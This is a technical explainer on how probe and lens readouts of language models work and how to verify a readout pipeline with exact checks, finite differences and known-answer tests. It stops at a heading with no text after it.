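# How reliable probe and lens readouts of language models are across layers, model sizes and numerical precision, and how to check a readout pipeline

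## What probes and lenses read, and where a pipeline can break

Probes and lenses are tools for inspecting the inside of a language model. A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next. Along the way it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, which people can't interpret directly. A probe converts an activation into a label or a score, such as the probability that a passage is in Spanish. A lens converts it into a ranked list of words. Researchers use these readouts to find out whether a model has computed something that is missing from its output. Some also use them for safety checks. For example, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies lenses to the changes that fine-tuning makes, to look for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off).

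A readout returns a result even when its input is wrong. A lens that receives the wrong vector still ranks the whole vocabulary, and the top of the list may look sensible. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a page that accompanies lens files on Hugging Face, describes four wrong attempts to compute a lens before a correct one, and reports that none of the four "produced a visible symptom". Much of the practical knowledge about lenses comes from pages like this one, which are written by single users and not peer reviewed. Their bug reports are usually easy to check, but their broader findings deserve more caution.

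### The residual stream and the unembedding

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Ni and Zou, in *Silent Dissent* (2026), worked with four models whose vocabularies hold between 128,256 and 262,144 tokens. At each token position a transformer, the usual design for these models, keeps one vector, the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and every layer then adds an update. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and part from a small network that works within the position. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step from one layer to the next as

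`h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)`

where h_l is the residual stream at layer l and F_l is what the layer adds. After the last layer, L, the model normalises the vector, which mainly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. The result is one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Only the final vector has to be in a form that W_U can decode. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* explains that the residual stream has no built-in basis, so each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits later computation. Belrose and colleagues measured this drift in the open model Pythia 12B and found that the overall statistics of activations become less similar as more layers separate them. Reading a middle layer therefore requires choosing a way to translate its activations.

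### Four readouts

A linear probe needs examples with labels. The researcher collects activations, marks each one (Spanish or not Spanish, say), and fits a weight vector w and an offset b:

`p(label | h_l) = σ(w · h_l + b)`

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe for a quantity such as a date omits σ, which makes it an ordinary linear regression.

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips the fitting and treats the middle layer as if it were the last:

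`logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))`

The logit lens in effect assumes that all later layers add nothing. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the tuned lens, probes and sparse autoencoders (learned dictionaries of features). Of the four methods, only the logit lens required no training data.

The tuned lens puts a learned correction in front of the same decoder. Each layer has its own matrix A_l and its own offset b_l:

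`tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))`

Training picks A_l and b_l to minimise the expected KL(p_final || p_lens). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The target, p_final, is the model's own output distribution at that position, so training needs no human labels.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also inserts a matrix, but obtains it from derivatives. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Suppose that someone nudges the residual stream at layer l and position t by a tiny amount. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at position t and, through attention, at every later position t'. A matrix of derivatives,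 the Jacobian, describes that shift to first order. The J-lens averages these matrices over prompts, over starting positions t and over all positions t' at or after t:

`J_l = E[ ∂h_{L,t'} / ∂h_{l,t} ]`, with t' ≥ t

`J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))`

Gurnee and colleagues use 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. Replacing J_l with the identity matrix turns the formula into the logit lens. Unlike the formula, the reference implementation, *jacobian-lens*, sums over target positions and averages only over starting positions, according to its README. For prompts of equal length, this changes J_l by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes.

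### A worked example

In a toy example, the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in W_U are *web* = (1, 0), *spider* = (0, 1) and *eight* = (−1, −1). The prompt is a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. At some middle layer, the activation is h = (3, 1). The normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its components, which is √5 ≈ 2.24 for h.

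The logit lens scores h as it stands and puts *web* first. For the J-lens, suppose that the corpus has two prompts, with one Jacobian each:

`J(1) = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]`  and  `J(2) = [[−1, 1], [1, 1]]`

Their average is [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which swaps the two coordinates. Information this layer stores along the first axis generally ends up on the second in the model's output. The J-lens therefore gives scores of (1, 3) and ranks *spider* first. J(1) alone would have sent h to (4, 2) and kept *web* first, but its diagonal entries are specific to the first prompt, and the second prompt's entries cancel them in the average.

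A tuned lens can produce yet another readout. If the model goes on to output *eight*, training may set A to the identity and b to (−5, −5), which moves h to (−2, −4).

| Readout | Vector before normalisation | *web* | *spider* | *eight* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (3, 1) | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| J-lens | (1, 3) | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Tuned lens | (−2, −4) | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

All three programs are correct, and they disagree because they compute different things.

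A similar pattern appears in a real model. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reports readouts for the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" became visible after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21, and a spider token ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. This example covers only one prompt on one model, so it doesn't measure how much the lenses differ in general.

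### What each readout is built to find

A probe can learn any feature that predicts its labels. If every training passage about spiders happens to contain the word "web", the probe with w = (1, 0) in the example above will appear to detect spiders until it is tested on a spider passage without that word. Even a probe without this fault shows only that a linear rule can recover the information from the activation. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

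The tuned lens is built to anticipate the model's final output, so it is the natural choice for estimating what the model would answer if it stopped at a given layer. Belrose and colleagues found that its predictions were closer to the final ones than the logit lens's across the models they tried, and much less biased. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens favoured some tokens over others so strongly that its average output differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

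Gurnee and colleagues find the tuned lens less useful than the logit lens or the J-lens for reading intermediate steps that the model never states. They attribute this to its correlational training objective. The lens learns to infer the output from early signals, so it tends to "skip ahead" to that output. On a prompt that leads from a planet to its colour, the J-lens gave *color*, then *Mars*, then *red* as depth increased. The tuned lens gave *red* from 38% of the way through the model onward, with *Mars* ranked lower. In early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the offset b_l, which is the same for every input.

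Gurnee and colleagues developed the J-lens, and they chose the six prompts in their side-by-side comparison to show the other lenses' weaknesses. Their larger comparison scores a lens by whether it recovers known intermediate concepts, the task they designed the J-lens for. They also report that the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and that the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. They count the J-lens's weaker prediction as a virtue, which is reasonable only if the aim is to see intermediate steps.

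Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked for a public review, accepts the finding. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026) he explains it by the difference between a regression and a derivative. A regression asks what the final layer usually contains when the middle layer is thinking about basketball, and so it picks up everything that later layers go on to compute from basketball. A derivative asks what the model would become more likely to output if the activation contained very slightly more basketball, a change too small to set off that further processing. (He describes the tuned lens loosely as a regression between residual streams. Its actual target is the output distribution.)

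The contrast depends on how the activations are distributed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the average Jacobian equals the least-squares slope exactly when the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, given mild smoothness conditions. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the later layers compute f(h) = h³. If h is standard normal, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. If h is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the average derivative is still 3 but the slope is 1. Real activations are not Gaussian, so a J-lens and a regression on the same data will differ. The size of the difference has to be measured. In Qwen3-8B, the one model for which Yan and colleagues plot the error layer by layer, the difference shrank towards the output.

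The J-lens estimates an average causal effect on present and future tokens. Much of its advantage over the logit lens comes from including future tokens. Nanda points out that, in the developers' tests, versions restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only mildly. Position pairs also contribute very unevenly to the average. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total sensitivity. These are mainly pairs of positions close together, plus pairs involving a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others.

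The J-lens is constructed causally, but other lenses also have causal uses. When Bhalla and colleagues edited activations in four models to steer the output towards simple, concrete topics, the logit lens generally did best, ahead of probes and sparse autoencoders. Gurnee and colleagues got larger effects from J-lens directions than from logit lens or tuned lens directions, but that is a difference of degree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore overstates the case when it says the logit lens and tuned lens are largely without value for interventions.

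### From model file to score

Between the choice of a readout and a reported number lie eight steps, and each has at least one error that raises no exception.

The first is the model revision. A lens fitted on a base model loads without an error on the instruction-tuned version because the matrices have the same shape. Ni and Zou noticed that the available lens for one of their models, Gemma-4-E4B-it, came from the base model, so they fitted their own and kept the other for comparison. Such a mismatch can have little effect. When Belrose and colleagues moved a tuned lens from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, the divergence from the model's output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte. An increase that small is easy to overlook, and it may be larger for other pairs of models. The card for *jspace lenses* lists the exact model revision next to each lens file, so users can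 check for a mismatch.

A pipeline can also break at the tokenizer or the chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking in a conversation. Many templates begin with a start-of-text marker, and many tokenizers add their own. If both do, the model sees the marker twice and every later token shifts by one position, so code that reads position 12 gets the token before the intended one. The choice between the chat template and plain text also matters. Ni and Zou made this choice for each model on development data before running any test, and used a plain transcript for three models and the chat template for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

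The hook point is where the code copies the activation out of the network. The reference code copies the residual stream as it leaves a layer. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* at first captured it as it entered the layer, which produces the previous layer's lens instead. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens, where 1 means identical direction, and the paper describes this as "close enough to look like noise rather than a bug".

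A pipeline can also read the wrong token position. The example in the *jacobian-lens* README uses the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" and reads position −2, which is "boot", the token that completes the clue to the country. Ni and Zou read the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. Either position can be right, but an index that counts from the end can pick the wrong token when prompts are batched. If a program pads the prompts on the right to equal length, position −1 is a real token only in the longest prompt and a padding token in the rest.

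In their normalisation layers, most model families multiply each rescaled component by a stored weight, but Gemma models multiply by one plus the stored weight. Code that leaves out the one scales the dimensions by the wrong amounts, which changes the ranking of the tokens. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the J-lens, avoids this error by calling the model's own normalisation module. Gemma 2 also passes its logits through a soft cap, 30·tanh(x/30). Omitting the cap changes the probabilities but not the ranking, so a test that checks only ranks cannot detect the omission. The derivative of the normalisation depends on the context, as *REVEAL* (2026) notes, so averaging Jacobians of the residual stream is not the same as averaging the effects on the logits. The J-lens averages the Jacobians, so its scores are only approximately average effects on the logits.

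A lens file may target a different layer than its user assumes. Gurnee and colleagues' main formula takes derivatives of the final layer, but their default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 targets the layer before it, because including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier. Files for both targets have the same shape, so the shape doesn't show which layer was used. The card for one widely used collection, *jacobian lens*, names the fitting library but gives no fit settings. Another collection, also titled *jacobian lens*, offers lenses for other target layers, and its card includes the script that made them.

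That script loads the model in bfloat16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so a layer that adds 0.9 to a component of 300 leaves it at 300, with no warning. More digits help, but not always enough. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, checked derivatives in float64 because the large activations in GPT-2's late layers swamped the signal in float32.

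The last stage of the pipeline is scoring. Tokenizers usually assign different tokens to "spider", "Spider" and " spider" with a leading space, so a search for one can miss another at the top of the list. The tutorial *The Jacobian lens* warns that its rank charts track only the form with the leading space. Longer names need a separate rule. Ni and Zou take the first token of each content word in a name and keep the best rank among them. They also discard any token that two competing answers share, since otherwise "New" would count as evidence for both New York and New Delhi.

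### Three questions to keep apart

Tests with exact answers can check whether the code computes the intended quantity. For example, the J-lens with an identity matrix must reproduce the logit lens, and a derivative must agree with the measured effect of a small change to the activation. Passing such tests is no evidence that the quantity is useful. The implementation in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* matched the logit lens exactly and agreed with the measured effect of small changes to within about one part in a million, but the replication still failed.

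To test whether the quantity carries the information, a researcher needs some prompts for which they know what should appear and others for which nothing should.

A readout that works on one model may fail on another model, at another layer or at lower numerical precision. The logit lens gave sensible predictions on GPT-2, where nostalgebraist first tried it. Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

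## Exact checks that the code computes the intended readout

For certain inputs, the definition of a lens determines the output, whatever the model has learned. Code that returns anything else has a bug or implements a different definition. *JLence* includes four checks that use such inputs, and they take seconds to run on an Apple M3 Max.

One person wrote *JLence* from a blog post's description of the J-lens, without using Anthropic's code, and ran the checks on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b ("7B" means about 7 billion parameters). The failed replication on GPT-2 is also an individual's work and includes two of the same checks. Both projects' error figures are self-reported, but anyone with the code can rerun the checks. According to its README, *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's reference code, is not maintained. The README doesn't mention a test suite, so users should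 run the checks themselves.

### The final layer must reproduce the model's logits

The first check applies the logit lens to the residual stream after the last layer and compares the result with the model's own logits. Both calculations use the same normalisation and unembedding, so they must agree. *JLence* reports a largest difference of 0.0 on all four models. An exact zero is possible because its lens calls the model's own normalisation module and output matrix. Code that does the same arithmetic in a different order will show small rounding differences and needs a tolerance.

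The comparison should cover all the logits, because the top token can be right by luck. Suppose the final vector is (1, 7) and the vocabulary has two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The root mean square is 5, so rescaling gives (0.2, 1.4). The model stores the normalisation weights (1, −0.5) and, like Gemma, adds one to each, so the true multipliers are (2, 0.5).

| What the code does | Logit of A | Logit of B | Top token |
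|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |
| Forgets to add one | 0.20 | −0.70 | A |
| Ignores the weights | 0.20 | 1.40 | B |
| Applies the multipliers twice | 0.80 | 0.35 | A |
| Normalises a vector that is already normalised | 1.40 | 0.61 | A |

Code that ignores the weights still puts B first, so only the full logits expose it.

Errors like these arise easily when a pipeline combines code from two libraries. According to its README, *TransformerLens*, a library for inspecting activations, has an older loader that folds the normalisation weights into neighbouring weights by default. For the final normalisation, this means multiplying W_U by the normalisation weights in advance. The library's newer loader keeps the original weights. Using a folded W_U with the model's own normalisation module applies the normalisation weights twice, and using an original W_U with a normalisation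 that has no weights leaves them out. A pipeline can also normalise twice if it applies the final normalisation to the last vector in the list of hidden states from Hugging Face's transformers library, because that vector has usually been through it already.

A mismatch can also be harmless. The older *TransformerLens* loader centres weights as well, and centring the unembedding subtracts the same amount from every token's logit. The softmax probabilities stay the same, but a comparison of raw logits fails. Subtracting each set of logits' own mean before the comparison prevents this false failure.

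Some models, including Gemma 2, have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to score tokens at the output. Qwen2.5-7B has two separate matrices, so code that assumes a shared one decodes with the wrong matrix. Gemma also multiplies its embeddings by √d at the input, where d is the length of the residual vector, but not at the output. For Gemma-2-9b, d is 3,584, so repeating the multiplication at the output would make every logit about 60 times too large before the soft cap.

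The soft cap, 30·tanh(x/30), shrinks large logits most. It turns logits of 30 and 25 into 22.8 and 20.5, which reduces the first token's probability from 148 times the second's to about 11 times. Comparing full logits detects a missing cap.

This check can detect a wrong hook point if the same hook code captures every layer. If the hook captured each layer's input instead of its output, the last capture would be the second-to-last layer's output, and the logits wouldn't match. The check can't detect a wrong model revision, a wrong chat template or a doubled start marker, because both sets of logits come from the same faulty run. It also has to run on the lens calculation itself. In the interactive pages that *jacobian-lens* produces, the bottom row is the model's actual output, so a sensible bottom row is no evidence about the lens.

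### With the identity matrix, the J-lens must equal the logit lens

*JLence* and the GPT-2 replication both found no difference at all between the two lenses when J was set to the identity matrix. This check catches mistakes in the code around J, such as a missing normalisation, a different unembedding matrix or an off-by-one token position. It can't catch an error that both lens functions share, so the comparison with the model's own logits should come first.

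Testing with J set to the identity matrix also misses code that multiplies by the transpose of J, because the identity equals its own transpose. This mistake is easy to make because libraries usually store a batch of activations as rows, so the product J h becomes H Jᵀ. For J = [[1, 2], [0, 1]] and h = (1, 1), the correct product is (3, 1) and the transposed one is (1, 3). If each coordinate is one token's score, the mistake reverses the ranking.

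The other hidden error is normalising before multiplying by J, when the J-lens multiplies first and then normalises. Both orders give the same answer when J = I, but with an actual J, normalising first applies the normalisation weights to the wrong coordinates.

To expose both errors, the tester can replace the identity with a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, so that (a, b, c) becomes (c, a, b), and compare the output with a hand calculation. The transpose moves the coordinates the other way. Applying the matrix and the normalisation weights in the wrong order gives different logits unless all the weights are equal, because the weights stay in place while the coordinates move.

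### The average over position pairs

The remaining checks concern J itself. When the source layer is the target layer, a nudge at position t changes the target vector at position t by exactly that nudge and leaves all other positions unchanged. The Jacobian from position t to position t' is therefore the identity when t' = t and zero when t' is later.

The J-lens averages over all pairs with t' at or after t. In a prompt of S tokens, the first position has S possible targets, the second has S − 1, and the last has only itself. Adding these up gives S(S+1)/2 pairs, of which S have t' = t. The average is

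`J_L = [S / (S(S+1)/2)] · I = [2 / (S+1)] · I`

With S = 3, there are six pairs, three of them at the same position, and each diagonal entry is 0.5. With S = 64, there are 2,080 pairs, and each diagonal entry is 2/65, or about 0.0308. All off-diagonal entries are zero. *JLence* reports exactly this pattern on its four models.

You can often identify the bug from the wrong value. If the code also counts pairs in which the target comes before the source, it divides by S² and gets 1/64, or about 0.0156. If it leaves out the same-position pairs, it gets zero.

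A diagonal of 1 can also be correct. The reference code sums over target positions, so each source position contributes one identity matrix, and their average is the identity. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* uses the same kind of sum and reports a value of 1.00000 at the target layer for both a Qwen model and Olmo.

The tester also has to know which layer is the target. The Olmo lenses target layer 30, the second-to-last layer in a model with layers 0 to 31, so a tester who looks for the identity at the final layer will not find it, even if the code is correct. The card for *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* lists layer 35, the final block, as the default target. It lists only layers 9, 18 and 21 to 27 as source layers, so a user would have to compute a Jacobian for layer 35 to run the check.

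Skipping positions also changes the expected value under the pair average. The Qwen3-8B fit uses sequences of up to 128 tokens and skips the first 16 positions. If only the other 112 positions count as sources and targets, the diagonal at the target layer should be 2/113 (0.0177) instead of 2/129 (0.0155). Under the summing recipe, the target layer still gives the identity.

*JLence* also relies on later tokens having exactly zero effect on earlier positions. To save time, it adds the same vector, set to zero, at every position of a layer, and differentiates the sum of the final vectors with respect to it. One backward pass, which computes derivatives from the output back to earlier layers, then yields one row of J for every layer. This shortcut sums over all S² pairs of positions, and the result is right only because the unwanted pairs, in which a later token would affect an earlier position,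 contribute zero. The Olmo card tests this property directly and reports no gradient from earlier outputs to later positions. A model with a faulty attention mask would fail the test.

The diagonal check involves no layers, so it doesn't test derivatives through them. It can also miss a wrong hook point. If the code captures a layer's input for both the source and the target, the two still coincide and the result is the identity.

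### Why a wrong scale stays hidden

The pair average and the summing recipe differ by a factor of (S+1)/2, which is 32.5 for 64 tokens and 64.5 for 128. Neither the ranking nor the probabilities show it. For any positive number c,

`norm(c·x) = c·x / rms(c·x) = c·x / (c·rms(x)) = norm(x)`

so replacing J with cJ leaves the readout unchanged. (Normalisation layers add a tiny constant under the square root, which matters only if J h is close to zero.) A programmer who divides by the wrong number of pairs will therefore get a perfect-looking lens.

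The same error spoils steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to push the model towards a word. Gurnee and colleagues steer with

`h ← h + α·v_y`

where v_y is the row of W_U J that belongs to token y, and α sets the strength. If J is 64.5 times too small, so is the push. Someone who copies α from an experiment that used the summing recipe may see almost no effect and wrongly conclude that the direction has no influence on the model.

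Some other uses are unaffected by an error in the vectors' scale. Gurnee and colleagues also swap two concepts by measuring how much of each J-lens vector an activation contains and exchanging the two amounts. If both vectors are c times too long, the measured amounts are c times too small, and the errors cancel. Removing the component along a vector and computing cosine similarity are also unaffected. But a monitor that raises an alarm when the raw score v_y · h passes a threshold does depend on the scale.

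The scale is harmless to readouts only if it is the same for every prompt. Suppose the code computes one matrix per prompt and then averages the matrices. Compared with the summing recipe, the pair average multiplies the matrix from a 16-token prompt by 2/17 and the matrix from a 128-token prompt by 2/129. This increases the short prompt's weight relative to the long one by a factor of about 7.6. The final J then differs in direction as well as size, so the readouts can change.

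### Comparing J with a small real perturbation

A finite-difference check tests the derivatives through the layers. The tester picks a random direction v, adds a small multiple ε of it to the residual stream at layer l, and runs the rest of the model. A second run subtracts the same amount. If F is the resulting final vector, summed or averaged over positions in the same way as J, then

`J v ≈ [F(h + εv) − F(h − εv)] / (2ε)`

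The right-hand side needs no backward pass, so it is an independent measurement. It has to use the same prompts as J. The check catches a transposed J, a layer accidentally cut out of the gradient calculation, and a known fault on Apple hardware that returns zeros instead of gradients without raising an error.

*JLence* found relative errors between 0.5% and 2.1% across its four models. These errors have two sources. The formula treats the model as linear over the step, which causes an error proportional to ε². It also subtracts two almost equal numbers, which loses digits (cancellation), and then divides the rounding error by 2ε, so this error grows as the step shrinks.

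For example, float32 numbers near 100,000 are about 0.0078 apart. Suppose a component of F is about 100,000 and its true derivative is 5. With ε = 0.001, the two runs should differ by 0.01, but their rounded float32 values can differ only by 0.0078 or 0.0156. The estimated derivative is then 22% too low or 56% too high. With ε = 0.1, the difference is 1, and rounding the two results adds an error of at most 0.8%. Rounding inside the network adds further error.

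Gemma-2-9b shows the effect in practice. *JLence* reports these errors:

| Step ε | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% |

The author used a step size of 0.01 for the smaller models and says Gemma-2-9b needed a larger one because its activations are larger. The figures fit that explanation, since a larger step would not have removed the 7% error if a wrong J had caused it. A tester who sees a large error should therefore try several step sizes before looking for a bug. An error that stays the same across them is more likely to come from the code.

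The step size also matters outside testing, because two of the *JLence* experiments estimate J h with finite differences instead of building the full matrix J. They decode that estimate, so a poorly chosen step size puts error directly into the readout.

Float64 mostly removes the rounding problem. The GPT-2 replication's maximum relative error in float64 was 8.4e-07, so a missing contribution of 1% would be obvious. A test that tolerates a 2% error could pass despite the omission. A sensible procedure is to test the code on a small model in float64, then repeat the check in float32 on the large model of interest.

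*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* also reports a close match. Its code computes the product of a chosen direction with the Jacobian in one backward pass, and the result agrees to 5.4e-07 with a Jacobian built in full. This comparison tests the one-pass shortcut, but it doesn't replace a test with a real perturbation, because a fault in the gradient software would affect both calculations if they both use it.

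Correct code can fail the finite-difference check if it computes a different variant of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a variant that holds attention patterns fixed while taking derivatives. A real perturbation changes those patterns, so the finite differences will disagree with this variant's derivatives unless the perturbed runs also hold the patterns fixed.

These checks can pass even if the hook point is wrong. If the code adds the perturbation at the same wrong place where it takes the derivative, the finite difference and the derivative will still agree. For vectors of equal length, the Olmo project's misleading cosine similarity of 0.96 corresponds to a difference of about 28% of their length, which even a loose finite-difference check would detect if the perturbation were added at the right place. The tester should therefore write the perturbation code separately. Another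 simple test is to capture the input and output of every layer and check that each layer's output equals the next layer's input.

### Equivalent checks for a trained probe

A probe's weights are learned from labelled examples, so no formula gives their correct values. A researcher can still check the rest of the pipeline exactly if they save a few examples at training time, each with its text, token numbers, activation and score.

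The first step is to reload the probe and reproduce the stored scores from the stored activations. This catches a lost offset, reversed labels, weights from the wrong layer and missing preprocessing. Many training scripts standardise activations by subtracting each component's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a probe has w = (0.5, −1) and b = 0.2, and the activation is (2, 0.4). If training used means of (1, 0) and standard deviations of (2, 0.5), the probe should receive (0.5, 0.8) and return a probability of 0.41. Code that skips the standardisation returns 0.69, which changes the predicted label.

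Reproducing scores from stored activations doesn't test how the pipeline extracts new activations. The researcher should also run the model on one saved text, extract the activation with a few lines of separate code, and compare it with the stored vector. Computing w · h + b by hand for that vector then checks the pipeline's score. A library change can cause a mismatch. The *TransformerLens* README warns that activations from its newer loader match Hugging Face's, not those from its older loader. A probe trained with the older loader may therefore receive different inputs after an upgrade. The library offers a compatibility mode that restores the old behaviour.

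As with a lens, the hook point needs a test that the output of one layer equals the input of the next. To check the token index, the researcher can print the token at the position the probe reads. A stronger test is to change one token in the prompt while keeping the prompt's length the same. Activations before that token must stay the same, and the activation at that position should change. If the probe is supposed to read the changed token but its score doesn't change at all, it is probably reading an earlier position.

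### Correct code can still read nothing useful

The four lens checks hold for any weights, so even an untrained model with random weights would pass them. They also hold for a J computed from a single prompt, so they can't show whether the fit used enough text. *JLence* passes them on all four models but warns that readouts from shallow layers are noisy when J is fitted on a small set of text.

The checks also don't show that a derivative is a good summary of what the later layers do. Suppose those layers compute f(h) = h². At h = 3, the derivative is 6, and a finite-difference check confirms it exactly. But the J-lens multiplies the derivative by the whole activation, which gives 18, while the true output is 9. Real models are nonlinear too, and a lens also averages over many prompts. In the GPT-2 replication, correct code produced a J-lens that did worse than the logit lens at almost every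 layer.

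## Known-answer tests, which read a concept that should be there

A known-answer test uses a prompt whose answer depends on an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, if the prompt asks how many legs the web-spinning animal has, a working lens should show "spider" at some middle layer.

The researcher first confirms that the model answers correctly, since a model that doesn't know the fact may never compute the intermediate concept. Before running the lens, they write down which tokens count as a hit, which position and layers they will read, and how high a token must rank. They set these criteria first because a list of words looks convincing to someone who already knows the answer, as *J-Space* points out about its own spider example.

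### The country shaped like a boot

The model card *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* reports one such reading on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. The prompt is "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", and the unstated intermediate concept is Italy. At the last token, " is", the lens showed "Italy", "Italian" and the Chinese word for Italy at layers 18 to 26. At layer 27, its top tokens included "euros" and the Chinese word for the euro.

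The Italy tokens are stronger evidence than "euro", which was already among the model's five most likely next tokens, so the lens may show it only because the model is about to output it. "Currency", another top token at layer 27, is in the prompt, so it shouldn't count as evidence.

The lens skips layers 19 and 20, so "layers 18 to 26" means seven layers. The reading came from an early lens fitted on 100 prompts, not the final one. The model's most likely next tokens were "the" and "called", ahead of "Euro". A check that accepts only the top token would reject this prompt, even though the model may have been about to write "the euro". Letting the model write a few more words would show whether it was.

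The *jacobian-lens* README applies the lens to this prompt one token earlier, at " boot". The model doesn't have to produce the answer until " is", so a working lens could show Italy but not the euro at " boot", and a tester who expected the euro there would record a failure. In a similar case described by Nanda, a model given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" looks up basketball at the "Jordan" token, and attention later moves it to the end of the prompt. A test plan should therefore name both the token to read at and its index.

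The plan should also specify which layers to read. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found mostly noise in the first third of the network, while the last few layers showed the next token. A range of layers between these is a reasonable starting point for another model, but the tester should use practice prompts to choose the final range and then score the lens on new ones.

### How little one hit shows

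Suppose a lens carries no information about the prompt, but each plausible token has a 1% chance of reaching the top ten at a given layer and position. If a tester makes m independent checks and counts any hit as a pass, the chance of at least one false hit is 1 − 0.99^m.

| What may count as a hit | Checks | Chance of a false hit |
|---|---|---|
| One token, one layer, one position | 1 | 1% |
| One token, any of 36 layers | 36 | 30% |
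| Any of three tokens, any of 36 layers | 108 | 66% |
| The same, at either of two positions | 216 | 89% |

Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the checks aren't independent and the real chance is lower than the table suggests. The 1% is also only an assumption. Scrambled-answer controls, which pair each prompt with another prompt's answer, measure the actual rate.

That rate depends on the token, because some lenses favour common tokens whatever the prompt. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, and the J-lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers when scored by the rank of the model's next token. Reading the top tokens revealed a problem that was not visible in the score: only nine different tokens ever came first across 60 prompts, and all of them were filler such as commas and spaces.

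### From one example to a pass rate

A pass rate needs a set of prompts and an interval that shows how uncertain the rate is. For s successes in n prompts, with p = s/n and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

`[ p + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)`

One success in one attempt gives an interval from 21% to 100% for the success rate. So even if the boot reading had followed a plan fixed in advance, it would be consistent with a lens that fails on most prompts.

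*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used a larger sample of 29 prompts on which the language model Minerva-7B gave a false answer, and looked for the true answer inside the model. The J-lens found it in 25 cases (interval 69% to 95%) and the logit lens in 21 (interval 54% to 85%). Both lenses were applied to the same prompts, so their results can be paired. The J-lens alone succeeded on four prompts and the logit lens alone on none. If the lenses were equally good, all four differences would favour the same lens with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so the test doesn't establish that the J-lens is better. Six differences, all in the same direction, would bring the probability below 0.05.

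This test differs from the usual design because the model's answers were wrong. A miss could mean that the lens failed or that the model didn't have the fact available.

The scoring rule must specify which word forms count. For the boot prompt, a rule might accept the country's name and its adjective, in English or Chinese, with any capitalisation and with or without a leading space. "Rome" and "Europe" would be misses. The same rule must apply to every prompt. Each added form raises the chance of a false hit, so the controls must accept the same number of forms.

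A demonstration in the tutorial *The Jacobian lens* shows why these rules matter. It applies the J-lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, on the prompt "La saison après l'été est l'" (the season after summer is). "Season" reached rank 2 in the readout, but it only translates a word in the prompt. "Autumn", the concept the model should work out, reached rank 9 at best. The model itself gave "année" (year) a probability of 67% and "automne" (autumn) 2%, so the prompt would not have qualified under the usual design.

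Wording also affects the rate. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to track the number of characters in each line of a passage. Depending on the phrasing, between 14% and 56% of the numbers at the top of the J-lens were correct. A set of prompts should therefore include several phrasings and several kinds of fact.

### The largest comparison of lenses

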